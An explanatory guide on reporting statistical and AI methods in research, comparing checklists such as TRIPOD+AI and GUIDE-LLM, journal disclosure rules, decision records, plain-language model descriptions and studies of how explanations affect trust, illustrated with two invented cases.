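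Many medical journals follow the *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which asks authors to describe their statistical methods in enough detail for a knowledgeable reader with the original data to check the results, and to name the software and its version. In the more specific SAMPL guidelines (2013), Thomas Lang and Douglas Altman ask authors to name each test, say which data they applied it to, and confirm that the data met its assumptions. The American Psychological Association's reporting standards also require effect sizes and confidence intervals, so that readers learn how large a difference is as well as whether it is significant.

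A typical sentence of this kind is short (the study is invented):

"We compared length of stay between readmitted and other patients with a two-sided Welch's t-test, using the function t.test in R, version 4.5.1."

The name of the test can decide the result. Suppose 10 readmitted patients stayed 9 days on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and 100 other patients stayed 6 days, with a standard deviation of 2. Welch's test estimates the spread of each group separately:

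t = (9 − 6) / √(6²/10 + 2²/100) = 1.57, p ≈ 0.15

Student's older t-test assumes that both groups have the same spread, so it pools them into a single variance of (9 × 6² + 99 × 2²) / 108 = 6.67:

t = (9 − 6) / √(6.67 × (1/10 + 1/100)) = 3.50, p ≈ 0.0007

R runs Welch's t-test by default, while the Python package SciPy runs Student's. If authors write only "we used a t-test", readers can't tell which test produced the results.

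In 2016, a working group of FORCE11, a community that tries to improve scholarly communication, published six principles for citing software in general. Two of them are that a citation should identify the specific version and that the identifier and description should outlast the software.

Some programs generate a description of what they did. fMRIPrep, which prepares brain scans for analysis, produces a methods paragraph after each run, listing the steps it performed, the versions of its tools and the papers to cite. Its developers ask users to copy the text into their papers unchanged. Authors who do so are unlikely to omit a step or report the wrong version.

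The researchers in case B could do the same with a few lines of code. Their script sends the settings with each request, and each reply from OpenAI's API includes the name of the model that answered. The script can save both and produce a sentence like this invented one: "gpt-4o-2024-11-20 labelled 5,000 answers in 3 runs from 6 to 10 July 2026, at temperature 0; the script could not read 4 of the 15,000 replies."

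Editors often extend these habits to AI. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, advises authors to name AI tools in the methods section as rigorously as any other research instrument. University of Turku's *"We used AI for editing" is not enough* makes the related argument that an AI literature search can affect validity because it misses some kinds of studies more than others. Researchers already have to discuss this kind of bias when they describe how they drew a sample.

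The comparison works well for case A, because the team can archive its own model, but less well for case B. A reader who sees "R, version 4.5.1" can download that version years later, read the code of t.test, and get the same p-value from the same data. The name gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is just as exact, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model, and the company may change or withdraw it. The researchers in case B therefore need to archive their 15,000 labels, whereas authors seldom need to archive the output of a t-test, since anyone can compute it again.

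### What the main checklists cover

Groups of experts have written reporting checklists for AI, usually for one field or type of study. Most groups use a *Delphi process*, in which a panel rates proposed items anonymously over several rounds and the organisers keep those that pass a threshold set in advance. *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), covers all clinical prediction models, from regression to neural networks. TRIPOD-LLM adapts that list to language models in health care. Its items include the model's name, version, training date, architecture and fine-tuning, according to *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, by Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), covers language models and other large general-purpose models in medicine.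 CLAIM is for medical imaging, REFORMS for machine learning in any science, and GUIDE-LLM, by Feuerriegel and colleagues, for behavioural and social science.

| Checklist | Items | How experts agreed | Architecture and settings | Data | Features | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | 27 (52 with subitems) | Rounds of 170 and 200; 70% threshold; final meeting | Type of model, building steps, the full model or how to run it | Sources, dates, who was eligible, missing values | How authors chose, defined and measured each one | Performance with intervals, also for key groups |
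| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | 19 (50 with subitems) | Shortened Delphi process | Name, version, architecture, fine-tuning | Training date, data sources | How authors designed and chose prompts | Metrics, human oversight, bias |
| REFORMS (2023) | 32 | Consensus of 19 researchers | Training, model selection, code | Source, sampling, sample size | Why each one is legitimate | Metrics, uncertainty, simpler models for comparison |
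| CLAIM (2024 update) | 44 | Delphi process | All layers and connections, starting weights, training settings | Sources, labels, who made them | Explanation methods, such as saliency maps, and their validation | Metrics, outside data, failures |
| REFINE (February 2026) | 44 | 54 experts, two rounds; 75% threshold | Architecture, size if available, adaptation, output settings | Origin, make-up, release date, separation of test data | Patient details in prompts; explanation methods | Metrics, groups, variation between runs, failures |
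| GUIDE-LLM (June 2026) | 14 | Rounds of 68 and 80; more than two-thirds | Exact version, access, settings | Handling of personal data; leakage optional | None | Human validation; other models optional |

An author can complete TRIPOD+AI without publishing attribution scores, because its items on features cover only how these inputs are defined and measured. That seems sensible for a minimum list, since readers easily misinterpret the scores. A team that publishes SHAP values has to look elsewhere for advice on comparison groups and near-duplicate features.

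Some TRIPOD+AI items cover details that a data scientist could easily overlook. If the team in case A counted readmitted patients several times in training, it has to say so and report whether it corrected the resulting overestimates of risk. It also has to say what a ward should do when a patient's value is missing. A separate list of 13 items covers the abstract, which is all that many readers see. These items include the number of patients who had the outcome, the features in the final model, and performance with confidence intervals.

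REFINE has a useful item on when a dataset became public, which helps readers judge the risk of leakage. Another item covers who operated the model and how many attempts they made. The checklist is long partly because the panel never voted an item out. All 39 original items passed in the first round, and the checklist then grew. About two-thirds of the contributors specialise in AI for radiology. Nobody outside the project tested the checklist before its release.

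### How GUIDE-LLM came to have 14 items

The GUIDE-LLM experts were much more selective. Ten organisers drafted 29 items for studies that use a language model as part of the research design rather than as an editing aid. In autumn 2025, 68 experts, including the organisers, rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). Only the item on environmental impact had a negative average. The organisers dropped it and merged several others, which left 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item, with no option to abstain.

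The table lists the 14 items that passed, the share of votes in favour of each, and what the researchers in case B could write for it. The entries for case B are invented.

| Item | In favour | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 97.5% | Sorting interview answers into categories |
| Degree of automation | 73.8% | Automatic, with hand-coding of 700 answers to choose the prompt and measure errors |
| Model name, size, exact version, date | 100% | OpenAI, gpt-4o-2024-11-20; size not public; 6–10 July 2026 |
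| Access and context | 85.0% | Programming interface; a separate request for each answer |
| Settings and number of runs | 93.8% | Temperature 0; three runs |
| Customisation | 83.8% | None |
| Memory across sessions | 78.8% | None |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Final prompt in the supplement; all 20 drafts in the repository |
| System-wide instructions | 87.5% | We added none |
| Personal or sensitive data | 75.0% | We removed names; interviewees agreed to processing by an outside company |
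| Human validation | 85.0% | Two people coded 500 random answers without seeing the model's labels |
| Processing of outputs | 77.5% | We kept the most frequent of three labels; a person settled 12 ties |
| Code for the model requests | 85.0% | In the repository |
| Funding and other ties | 72.5% | A university grant paid for the requests; no support from OpenAI |

Eight items fell short, and the organisers kept them as optional. One of them, conversation transcripts, got 53 of the 80 votes and needed 54. The TRIPOD+AI organisers, by contrast, took an item on involving patients and the public to their final meeting after it got 69% against a threshold of 70%, and it is now on the list.

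The item on training-data leakage got only 56.2%. In the first round it had the same average score, 0.7, as the item on processing outputs, which passed. Informal conversations with several panellists suggested that they had voted against items because they apply only to some studies, not because they are unimportant. That is a fair reason to leave an item off a short list, since a team that uses a model to write persuasive messages may have no test set to leak. But any author who reports a model's accuracy should treat the leakage item as compulsory.

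The same goes for comparing the results with those of another model, which got 48.8%. Baumann and colleagues found that changing the model can change a study's conclusion, so this comparison is more important than an entry on memory in a paper that draws conclusions from a model's labels.

Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge some limitations of the panel. Panellists received co-authorship, the organisers wrote all the original items, and 68 of the 80 second-round voters were in North America or Europe. Still, the list is short enough to complete. On the GUIDE-LLM website, its developers advise researchers to fill it in during the study, while they can still look up versions and settings, and to attach it to the paper as supplementary material. If a detail already appears in the paper, the entry can just give its location.

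### Overlapping lists

Mese and colleagues compare REFINE with ten other checklists and frameworks for medical AI. A hospital team that used a language model to predict readmission from discharge letters could reasonably consult TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM, REFINE and REFORMS, and would then describe its test data once for each.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* finds that existing checklists already cover almost every detail missing from reports of such trials, though those checklists weren't written specifically for trials. To avoid more duplication, it proposes moving the settled items into CONSORT-AI, the checklist for trials of AI, instead of drawing up another set of requirements.

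Until somebody merges the checklists, authors can choose a main one that fits their type of study and add only the missing items from another. The main checklist would be TRIPOD+AI for case A and GUIDE-LLM for case B, with the leakage and comparison items added for case B. EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement*, a page in a register of health reporting guidelines, links to specialised versions for language models and for data from several hospitals.

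### Model cards

A *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short document that describes a model's training data, intended uses, test results and known limitations. Feuerriegel and colleagues distinguish it from GUIDE-LLM, which documents how researchers used a model in one study.

The team in case A should write a model card and keep it with the model's files. A hospital that obtains the model may never read the paper, so the card has to include the alarm threshold and the warning about dialysis patients. The researchers in case B can cite OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-4o and save a dated copy, since the company can edit its web pages. Readers can't learn from that documentation how well the model labels Polish interviews, so it doesn't replace any of the team's own tests.

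### What journals require

Journals' rules on AI have to cover two different uses: help with writing a paper, and work on the research itself. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Authors should use the acknowledgements to describe AI help with writing, and the methods section to describe the use of AI to collect data, analyse them or make figures. Mentioning ChatGPT only in the acknowledgements would therefore not be enough for case B.

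The publisher PLOS has had a similar rule. According to Enago's April summary, *PLOS AI Guidelines* (2026), authors had to use a dedicated part of the methods section to name the AI tools, explain how they validated the outputs and say which parts of the work the tools affected. On 2 December, PLOS Medicine (2026) published an editorial on updates to the publisher's AI policies.

The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* does not require AI disclosures. Turner (2026) supports this choice in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, arguing that such rules burden honest authors while dishonest ones can leave the box unticked. But the journal's editor expects authors to describe any AI they used to conduct the research in the methods section. There is therefore much less disagreement about where to report a model like the one in case B than about whether to mention help with grammar.

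Computer science conferences have their own policies on AI disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) surveys them and classifies the details in authors' statements, including why they used AI instead of another method. The team in case A should also explain its choice of method, because its logistic regression did almost as well as the boosted trees.

An international group is trying to replace the different AI disclosure rules with one standard for research articles. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, put a draft out for consultation from July to October. Authors would have to disclose AI use if another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about it to understand the work or judge its reliability. Spellchecking would not need to be disclosed, but many small uses together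 could, as could a decision that AI influenced, even if a person checked the result.

The draft sorts AI uses into 18 tasks, from idea generation to editing, with case B under "qualitative data analysis". It doesn't specify whether the information should go in the relevant sections of the paper or in a separate statement. A separate statement is easier to find and compare across papers, but it takes the details out of context and singles out AI use as something to confess. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), studies show that disclosing the use of generative AI can reduce trust in a work.

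Weaver and colleagues also ask whether authors who made no substantial use of AI should have to say so. When a paper doesn't mention AI, its authors may have used none, thought their use too minor to mention, or left it out. Requiring an explicit sentence would remove the ambiguity, but everyone would have one more form to complete.

For a study like case B, the methods section is clearly the better place to describe the model, because readers need the model's version beside the test of its accuracy. If the journal also wants a separate statement, it can be one sentence that directs readers to the methods section.

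### A record of decisions

Readers need more than the model's name to understand how it influenced a study. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026), Trattner points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. Because AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work so that others can check those choices. *Disclosure is not documentation* makes much the same distinction and accepts that a brief statement is often enough when AI is used to polish language.

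The UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* reports a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which analytical approaches it suggested or which of these the researchers accepted, rejected or revised.

Suppose the team in case A used an AI coding assistant while preparing its data. Its record could look like this (an invented example, not a format that Trattner prescribes):

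| Date | Suggestion from the assistant | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | Delete all stays over 90 days as errors | Rejected: some patients really stayed that long, so we checked each record |
| 20 January 2026 | Fill in missing living situations with the most common answer | Rejected: this would hide the gaps, so we added a "not recorded" category |
| 3 February 2026 | Split the admissions at random | Changed: we kept each patient's admissions together to prevent leakage |
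| 10 February 2026 | Score earlier stays and discharges as one group | Accepted: the two are equal for almost every patient |

The finished code would show how the team split the data, but not that the first version had leakage or that a person had to catch it. A reviewer who knows this might look more closely at the rest of the assistant's code. These four lines take minutes to write during the project, but a year later nobody may remember enough to write them.

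DADR's *Data Analysis Decision Records* describes a file format for such records. Researchers draft a decision, accept or reject it, and replace it if they change their minds. Software can then check whether the analysis code matches the accepted decisions.

A decision record still depends on the honesty and judgement of the people who keep it, and it can become a burden if it has to include everything. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* says that a typical writing project can produce hundreds of prompts, which would take many hours to find, redact and organise. Some authors might then find it easier not to mention the model. This is a good argument against requiring authors to disclose every conversation with a writing assistant, but it does not apply to the labelling prompt in case B, a single text that the script sent 15,000 times and that anyone can copy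 into a file.

### Three layers

Collins and colleagues let authors decide where each item should appear. Authors can move details into supplementary material if space is short, and should deposit further files in a repository with permanent free access. If a detail is unknown, they should say so.

Authors can divide the details among three places. The methods paragraph contains what a reader needs to decide whether to believe the result. A table in the supplement lists the details a reviewer would check. The repository holds everything needed to repeat the work, including files too large to print.

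| Detail | Methods paragraph | Supplement table | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact name and dates of use | Access, all settings, retirement status | List of software versions |
| Architecture and optimisation | Kind of model and main settings | Every training setting | Training code and random seeds; the model, if public |
| Training data | Source, dates and important gaps | Datasheet | The data, or artificial records on which the code runs |
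| Prompts | The model's task | Full text of the final prompt | Every prompt the authors tried |
| Influential features | Method and comparison group | Stability and randomised checks | Code for the scores |
| Reliability | How the authors measured it; figures go in the results | Errors by group, calibration | Each output with the correct answer, where privacy allows |
| AI's influence on decisions | Any choice that could change the result | Summary of such choices | Full decision record |
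| Missing details | One sentence on what is unexplained and what is withheld | Who holds each withheld detail, and why | Nothing further |

The repository helps other researchers test the result more than the methods section or supplement does. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that publishers are wrong to expect that more detailed reporting of AI use will improve integrity, and that demanding but vague rules have done little for replication. Authors who are short of time should therefore upload the code and outputs before polishing the disclosure statement. They can also add a small machine-readable file about AI's role in the code, data or paper. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a format for this file.

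The deposit should be a fixed version with a permanent identifier. A link to a laboratory's website may stop working, and a folder that the authors keep editing may no longer match the paper.

### Sample paragraphs for the two cases

Both paragraphs are examples with invented details, and the authors would adapt them to the journal. They omit the accuracy figures because those belong in the results section.

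Case A:

"We predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days from 20 variables that staff record before discharge. The model has 400 gradient-boosted trees with a maximum depth of 4 (XGBoost 3.0.2, learning rate 0.05). The data cover 40,000 admissions of 29,300 adults discharged from one city hospital between January 2022 and December 2025, excluding dialysis patients. We trained the model on 25,600 admissions, chose its settings and alarm threshold on 6,400, and tested it on 8,000, keeping all of a patient's admissions in the same group. We measured sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, and fitted a logistic regression for comparison. We computed SHAP scores using 1,000 training admissions as the comparison group; the scores describe the model, not the causes of readmission. An AI coding assistant helped us prepare the data. The supplement contains the datasheet, all settings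 and the TRIPOD+AI checklist; the repository contains the code, the model card and our record of decisions. We cannot fully explain how the 400 trees together produce one patient's risk. We withhold the patient records and the trained model because they could reveal information about patients, but researchers can apply to the hospital for access."

Case B:

"We used OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-11-20 to sort 5,000 interview answers in English and Polish into the categories of our coding manual. Between 6 and 10 July 2026, we sent each answer three times through OpenAI's API, at temperature 0 and without memory or web search, and kept the most frequent label. We chose the prompt by testing candidates on 200 hand-coded answers. To measure the model's errors, two people coded another 500 randomly drawn answers and could not see the model's labels. We corrected our estimates for these errors. We recorded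 the interviews in spring 2025, after OpenAI released this version of the model, and have not published them. We repeated the main analysis with a second model. The supplement contains the final prompt and the GUIDE-LLM checklist, and the repository contains the code, every prompt we tried and all 15,000 labels. Nobody can fully explain why the model gave a particular answer its label, and OpenAI withholds the model's architecture, weights and full list of training sources."

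## Saying it in plain language

A data scientist can follow the sample methods paragraphs for the two cases, but a ward nurse would probably not understand "gradient-boosted trees", nor an interviewee "temperature 0", so these readers need a different text. A text is in *plain language*, as the International Plain Language Federation defines it, if its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. Using short words is only one way to achieve this.

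Authors can test a draft on its readers. The team in case A could give its draft to 20 nurses and ask: "The program has flagged a patient. How likely is this patient to come back?" If eight of them answer "80%", those eight have confused the share of returning patients that the program flags (80%) with the share of flagged patients who return (47%). Asking the nurses whether the text was clear would not reveal this mistake, because people who misunderstand a text often think it was clear.

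Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, quote the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who says readers should be able to assess what they are told as well as understand it. A nurse may understand "the program finds 80 of every 100 returning patients" but can't judge the claim without knowing who tested the program and on which patients.

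### What a plain description contains

A plain description starts with what goes into the model and what comes out. In case A, 20 facts from the patient's record go in and an estimated risk comes out, with a flag if the risk is above a threshold. It helps to add what does not go in, such as doctors' notes and X-rays, because readers otherwise guess. An account in the ACR Bulletin, a magazine for radiologists, describes a sepsis model that used only vital signs, medicines, laboratory results and other illnesses. Hype about AI often led clinicians to think such tools could do more than they could.

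Risks are easier to understand as counts. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which is about describing AI to the public, cites evidence that readers who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". The same evidence supports giving absolute differences rather than relative ones. In the Swedish screening trial, women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, or about 2 fewer per 10,000 women, a difference that chance could explain. Authors should also give counts out of the same total, since few people can compare "1 in 8" with "3 in 40" at a glance.

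The description should specify which people are in the data. A nurse with a dialysis patient can't tell from "a large and diverse dataset" whether it included such patients, but can from "adults who stayed at least one night in one city hospital; no dialysis patients."

It should also say when not to use the model. Sendak and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in hospital so that doctors could start conversations about palliative care earlier. During planning, someone asked whether it could also decide who should go to intensive care. The developers saw the danger only after some thought. Patients may have a low predicted risk because they usually receive intensive care, like the asthma patients in the pneumonia example.

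The text should say what is missing and why. "We do not know why the program labelled your answer this way" suggests that someone else might know. Authors can write "nobody can fully explain this" if the detail is unexplained, or "the company has not told us" if it is withheld.

### Three sentences rewritten

The first and last rows of the table describe case A. The middle row describes an imagined model at another hospital, where age had the highest attribution score.

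| Technical sentence | Plain version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| The model has 400 gradient-boosted trees with a maximum depth of 4. | The program uses 400 small flowcharts, which each ask up to four yes-or-no questions about a patient. Each flowchart gives a number, and the program turns the total into a risk. | The 400 flowcharts vote on whether the patient will return. |
| Age had the highest mean absolute SHAP value (0.35, in log-odds). | On average, age changed the program's estimate more than any other fact about the patient did. | The model looks at age first. |
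| Sensitivity was 80% (95% interval 77–83%) and specificity 90%; 10% of patients returned. | Of every 1,000 patients, about 100 return within 30 days. The program flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 90 who do not return. | A patient whom the program flags has an 80% chance of returning. |

Every plain version leaves something out. The first omits that training adds the trees one at a time, each to reduce the errors of those before it. Another team could not rebuild the model from this description, but a nurse doesn't need that detail. The false version is misleading because it describes a vote, in which every flowchart counts equally, while the model adds up the flowcharts' numbers. If three flowcharts give +0.9, −0.2 and −0.3, the total is +0.4, so the risk goes up even though two of the three lower it. Readers who imagine a vote may also think that a risk of 70% means that 280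 of the 400 flowcharts said yes.

The plain sentence about age omits the size of the score, its units and the comparison group. It also doesn't show whether being older raises the estimate, but neither does the SHAP value in the technical sentence, because it leaves out the sign. "The model looks at age first" adds a claim about order that the score doesn't support, and many of the flowcharts may begin with a different question. A reader could conclude that age alone determines the estimate for an 85-year-old, or that a young patient with six earlier stays is safe. The words "on average" have to stay because another fact may matter more for a particular patient.

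The plain sentence about reliability leaves out the margin of error, which "about 80 (77 to 83)" would restore. The sentence is also true only at this alarm threshold and in a hospital where one patient in ten returns. The false version contains the same mistake the eight nurses made, and a doctor who repeated it would frighten patients whose real chance of returning is slightly under half.

Leaving out a detail is usually harmless if the reader would still make the same decision without it. A false description leads readers to expect something the model doesn't do.

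### The Model Facts label

Developers and clinicians at Duke University designed a one-page format for readers who have to act on a model's output. They had first held workshops in which statisticians explained neural networks in plain English, but according to the ACR Bulletin, clinicians needed something much simpler, closer to the label on packaged food. Sendak and colleagues published the result, the *Model Facts* label, in 2020. It has seven parts:

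- the model's name, version and location
- a summary
- how the model calculates the risk
- validation and performance
- uses and directions
- warnings
- other information, with links to publications

The published example describes a sepsis model and warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in an intensive care unit without further evaluation, or for assigning treatment automatically. Each hospital needs its own label with results from its own patients. In case A, the model failed on dialysis patients at the second hospital, so that hospital's label would have had to report the model's results for those patients.

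The sample label from Sendak and colleagues isn't entirely in plain language. It includes the AUC, even though they write that the AUC gives a clinician who receives an alert "no actionable guidance". They also concede that the label needs rigorous testing and that experts in risk communication advise against using words alone.

Later formats are longer. The template in DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025), from the same Duke institute, adds fields for monitoring after launch, who paid for the model and who ran the external tests. Knowing who paid and who ran the tests helps readers assess the figures. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024), from the Coalition for Health AI, also has fields for uses to avoid, known biases and the other companies involved. But few clinicians may have seen such a document. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview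 study, notes that model cards are not yet widely used and calls for mandatory documentation like the leaflet in a medicine box.

### Guidance in the UK

*Explaining decisions made with AI*, written by the UK regulator ICO with the Alan Turing Institute, is for organisations that have to explain a decision to the person it affects. It divides explanations into six types: the reasons for the decision, who is responsible, which data the organisation used, how it sought fairness, how safe and accurate the system is, and what effects the decision may have. For a flagged patient in case A, nobody can give the reasons in full, but the hospital can still tell the patient the error rate and name someone to ask.

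ICO's *Explaining AI in practice*, the second part of the guidance, covers how to choose among these types and how to use additional tools to get partial reasons from a black box. ICO's *The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code, so it is not binding. The regulator has been reviewing the guidance since a new data law passed in June 2025.

The ICO also consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the draft tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works". Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice, which the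 law firm expected before the end of the year.

### The US rule that ends in December

The United States went further and made disclosure compulsory for some health software, but only briefly. Since January 2025, companies that sell federally certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, have had to show users 31 facts about the tool. These "source attributes" include who built and paid for it, which patients it is meant for, its training data, its known risks and how well it performed in tests.

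The requirement is still in force on 5 December 2026 but ends on 28 December. The health technology office ONC issued the rule that removes it, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October. ONC had proposed deleting 34 of its 60 certification criteria and eventually deleted 14, but it kept its plan to drop the AI disclosures. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers also no longer have to show that they manage the risks of these tools or keep the information up to date.

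Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the disclosures' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

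These commenters have the better argument. If nurses don't open a 31-item list in the middle of a shift, it doesn't suit them, but a purchasing committee has time to read it and must decide whether to buy the tool. Many predictive tools also fall outside the FDA's review. From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them in its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The list is still a useful outline for authors, though the rule never covered them.

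### Whether readers understand more or only trust more

Research on readers gives some support for keeping texts short. *Impact Assessment Card* describes a test by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than a short version. But the test relied on the readers' own opinions, and a short card can seem clear because it leaves out the difficult parts.

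Many studies measure trust instead of understanding. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. In one experiment, each patient chose between two labels 16 times. Information about official approval, high accuracy, checking by a doctor or other clinician, and a benefit over usual care made patients more likely to trust the app, by 14% to 19%, and raised acceptance by 13% to 18%. In the second experiment, patients rated four labels one at a time, and the same information multiplied the odds of a higher rating for trust or willingness to use the app by about 1.5 to 1.7.

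Patients have good reason to trust a more accurate device more. The other results are harder to interpret because the app didn't exist, so no one could be right or wrong to trust it. Telling patients that a doctor checks each result may reassure them just as much when the doctor has only ten seconds to do it.

Explanations can have a similar effect on clinicians. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, participants rated whether explanations had increased their trust in a model's predictions, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. The average rating was 0.54 for attribution scores, 0.37 for examples of what would have changed the prediction, and 0.30 for simple rules. The differences are small, but attribution scores, which readers most easily misinterpret, were rated highest. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports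 that 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report "increases trust" in a model that reads heartbeats, and calls the survey results "strong validation". The survey collected only opinions, so a persuasive report on a wrong prediction could have scored just as well.

To test whether explanations help people notice a model's errors, researchers need a model that makes errors. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. When they also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions, many of which highlighted irrelevant parts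 of the X-ray, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level. The small difference between these two drops could be due to chance, so the explanations gave little or no protection.

A plain warning may do more than a heat map. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested five introductions to a skin cancer AI system on a representative UK sample of 418 people. Participants then judged the system's output on 15 images and could earn a bonus for estimating its accuracy well. Each image came with a cancer score, a heat map and a reliability score, which was low if the image was unlike the training data. Some cases contained a conflict, such as a cancer score of 98 with a reliability score of 11.

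One introduction warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction, even though the skin was the same. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's trust matched the system's performance, and only in their ratings of individual images, not in their general trust in the system. Which 15 images people happened to see made much more difference than any introduction. Their judgement also didn't improve as they went along, which is not surprising, since they never learned the correct diagnoses.

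For authors, this suggests putting a limitation next to the result it affects. The readmission software in case A could show "not tested on dialysis patients" beside a dialysis patient's score instead of only in a manual. Changing the order of work may also help. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to rely too heavily on AI if they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the system's. A nurse could record a first impression of the patient before opening the score, though this takes time on every admission.

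### Telling participants and patients

People read a consent form to decide whether to let a system handle their data, so the form should not be written to win their trust. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, information about data privacy influenced patients less than information about accuracy or approval did. A consent form still has to include privacy information, because participants can't agree to send their words to a company they don't know about.

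The researchers in case B could have written (the details are invented):

"We will remove names from your answers and send the answers to OpenAI, a company in the United States. Its AI program will label them by theme, such as 'distrust' or 'fear'. The program makes mistakes, so people on our team will check several hundred answers. The labels are for research only and will not affect any service you receive. OpenAI says it deletes the answers within 30 days and does not use them to train its programs. We cannot check this. Nobody can fully explain why the program chooses a particular label. If you say no to the AI program, you can still take part in the interview, and a person will label your answers instead. You can change your mind until 1 June 2026, before we send anything."

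In the form, the researchers promise to remove names but don't call the answers anonymous, because someone who says "I was the only midwife on the island" is easy to identify without a name. Offering a human coder gives participants a real choice, but the researchers can only offer one if they have budgeted for the coding.

In case A, the ethics committee waived individual consent for the research. If the hospital then starts using the model, it should tell patients. A leaflet could say (also invented):

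"Before you go home, a computer program estimates how likely you are to need hospital care again within 30 days. It uses 20 facts from your record, such as your age and earlier stays. If it flags you, a nurse may arrange a phone call after you leave. The program does not decide when you go home. Of every 100 people it flags, about 47 come back. It does not flag about 20 of every 100 people who come back. We have not tested it on people on dialysis. We do not yet know whether using it prevents return visits. We cannot give you the full reason for your result, but you can ask the ward nurse which facts it used and whether they are correct."

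The team has tested only the program's predictions, so it has no benefit over usual care to report. A hospital might still most like to leave out the sentence about preventing return visits, since such a benefit was among the four things that raised patients' trust. The leaflet also avoids saying that the program "compares you with earlier patients", because the finished model doesn't search those patients' records. Training used the records to build the flowcharts.

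A lay summary of results should include the errors too. For case B it could read: "About 5 in every 100 answers expressed fear (probably between 4 and 6). The AI program had counted 9 in every 100, but we corrected the figure after people checked a sample." The summary shouldn't say that AI found a difference between age groups, because that difference was not significant in two of the repeated analyses.

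## Whether reporting rules change what authors disclose

Published papers rarely include as much detail as the sample paragraphs for the two cases, even in fields that have had a reporting checklist for years.

### How complete the papers are

Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored the reporting in 53 studies of models that predict how ill a COVID-19 patient will become. The 22 studies that used machine learning met an average of 28% of the items in the TRIPOD+AI checklist. The 31 that used conventional statistics met an average of 38% of the items in TRIPOD, the 2015 checklist that TRIPOD+AI replaced.

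The two percentages come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show that machine-learning researchers report less. TRIPOD has 37 subitems and TRIPOD+AI has 52. The review matched one broad TRIPOD item, on supplementary material, with five TRIPOD+AI items on conflicts of interest, the protocol, registration, data and code. A paper could satisfy the broad item and still fail most of the five. All 53 studies were published between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI came out in April 2024, so the machine-learning authors could not have consulted the list the reviewers used to score their papers.

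| What the paper should report | Conventional studies (TRIPOD) | Machine-learning studies (TRIPOD+AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 90% | 23% |
| How authors prepared or selected the features | 6% | 50% |
| Handling of missing data | 35% | 9% |
| Reason for the sample size | 0% | 0% |
| The full model | 13% | 5% |
| Limitations of the study | 94% | 86% |

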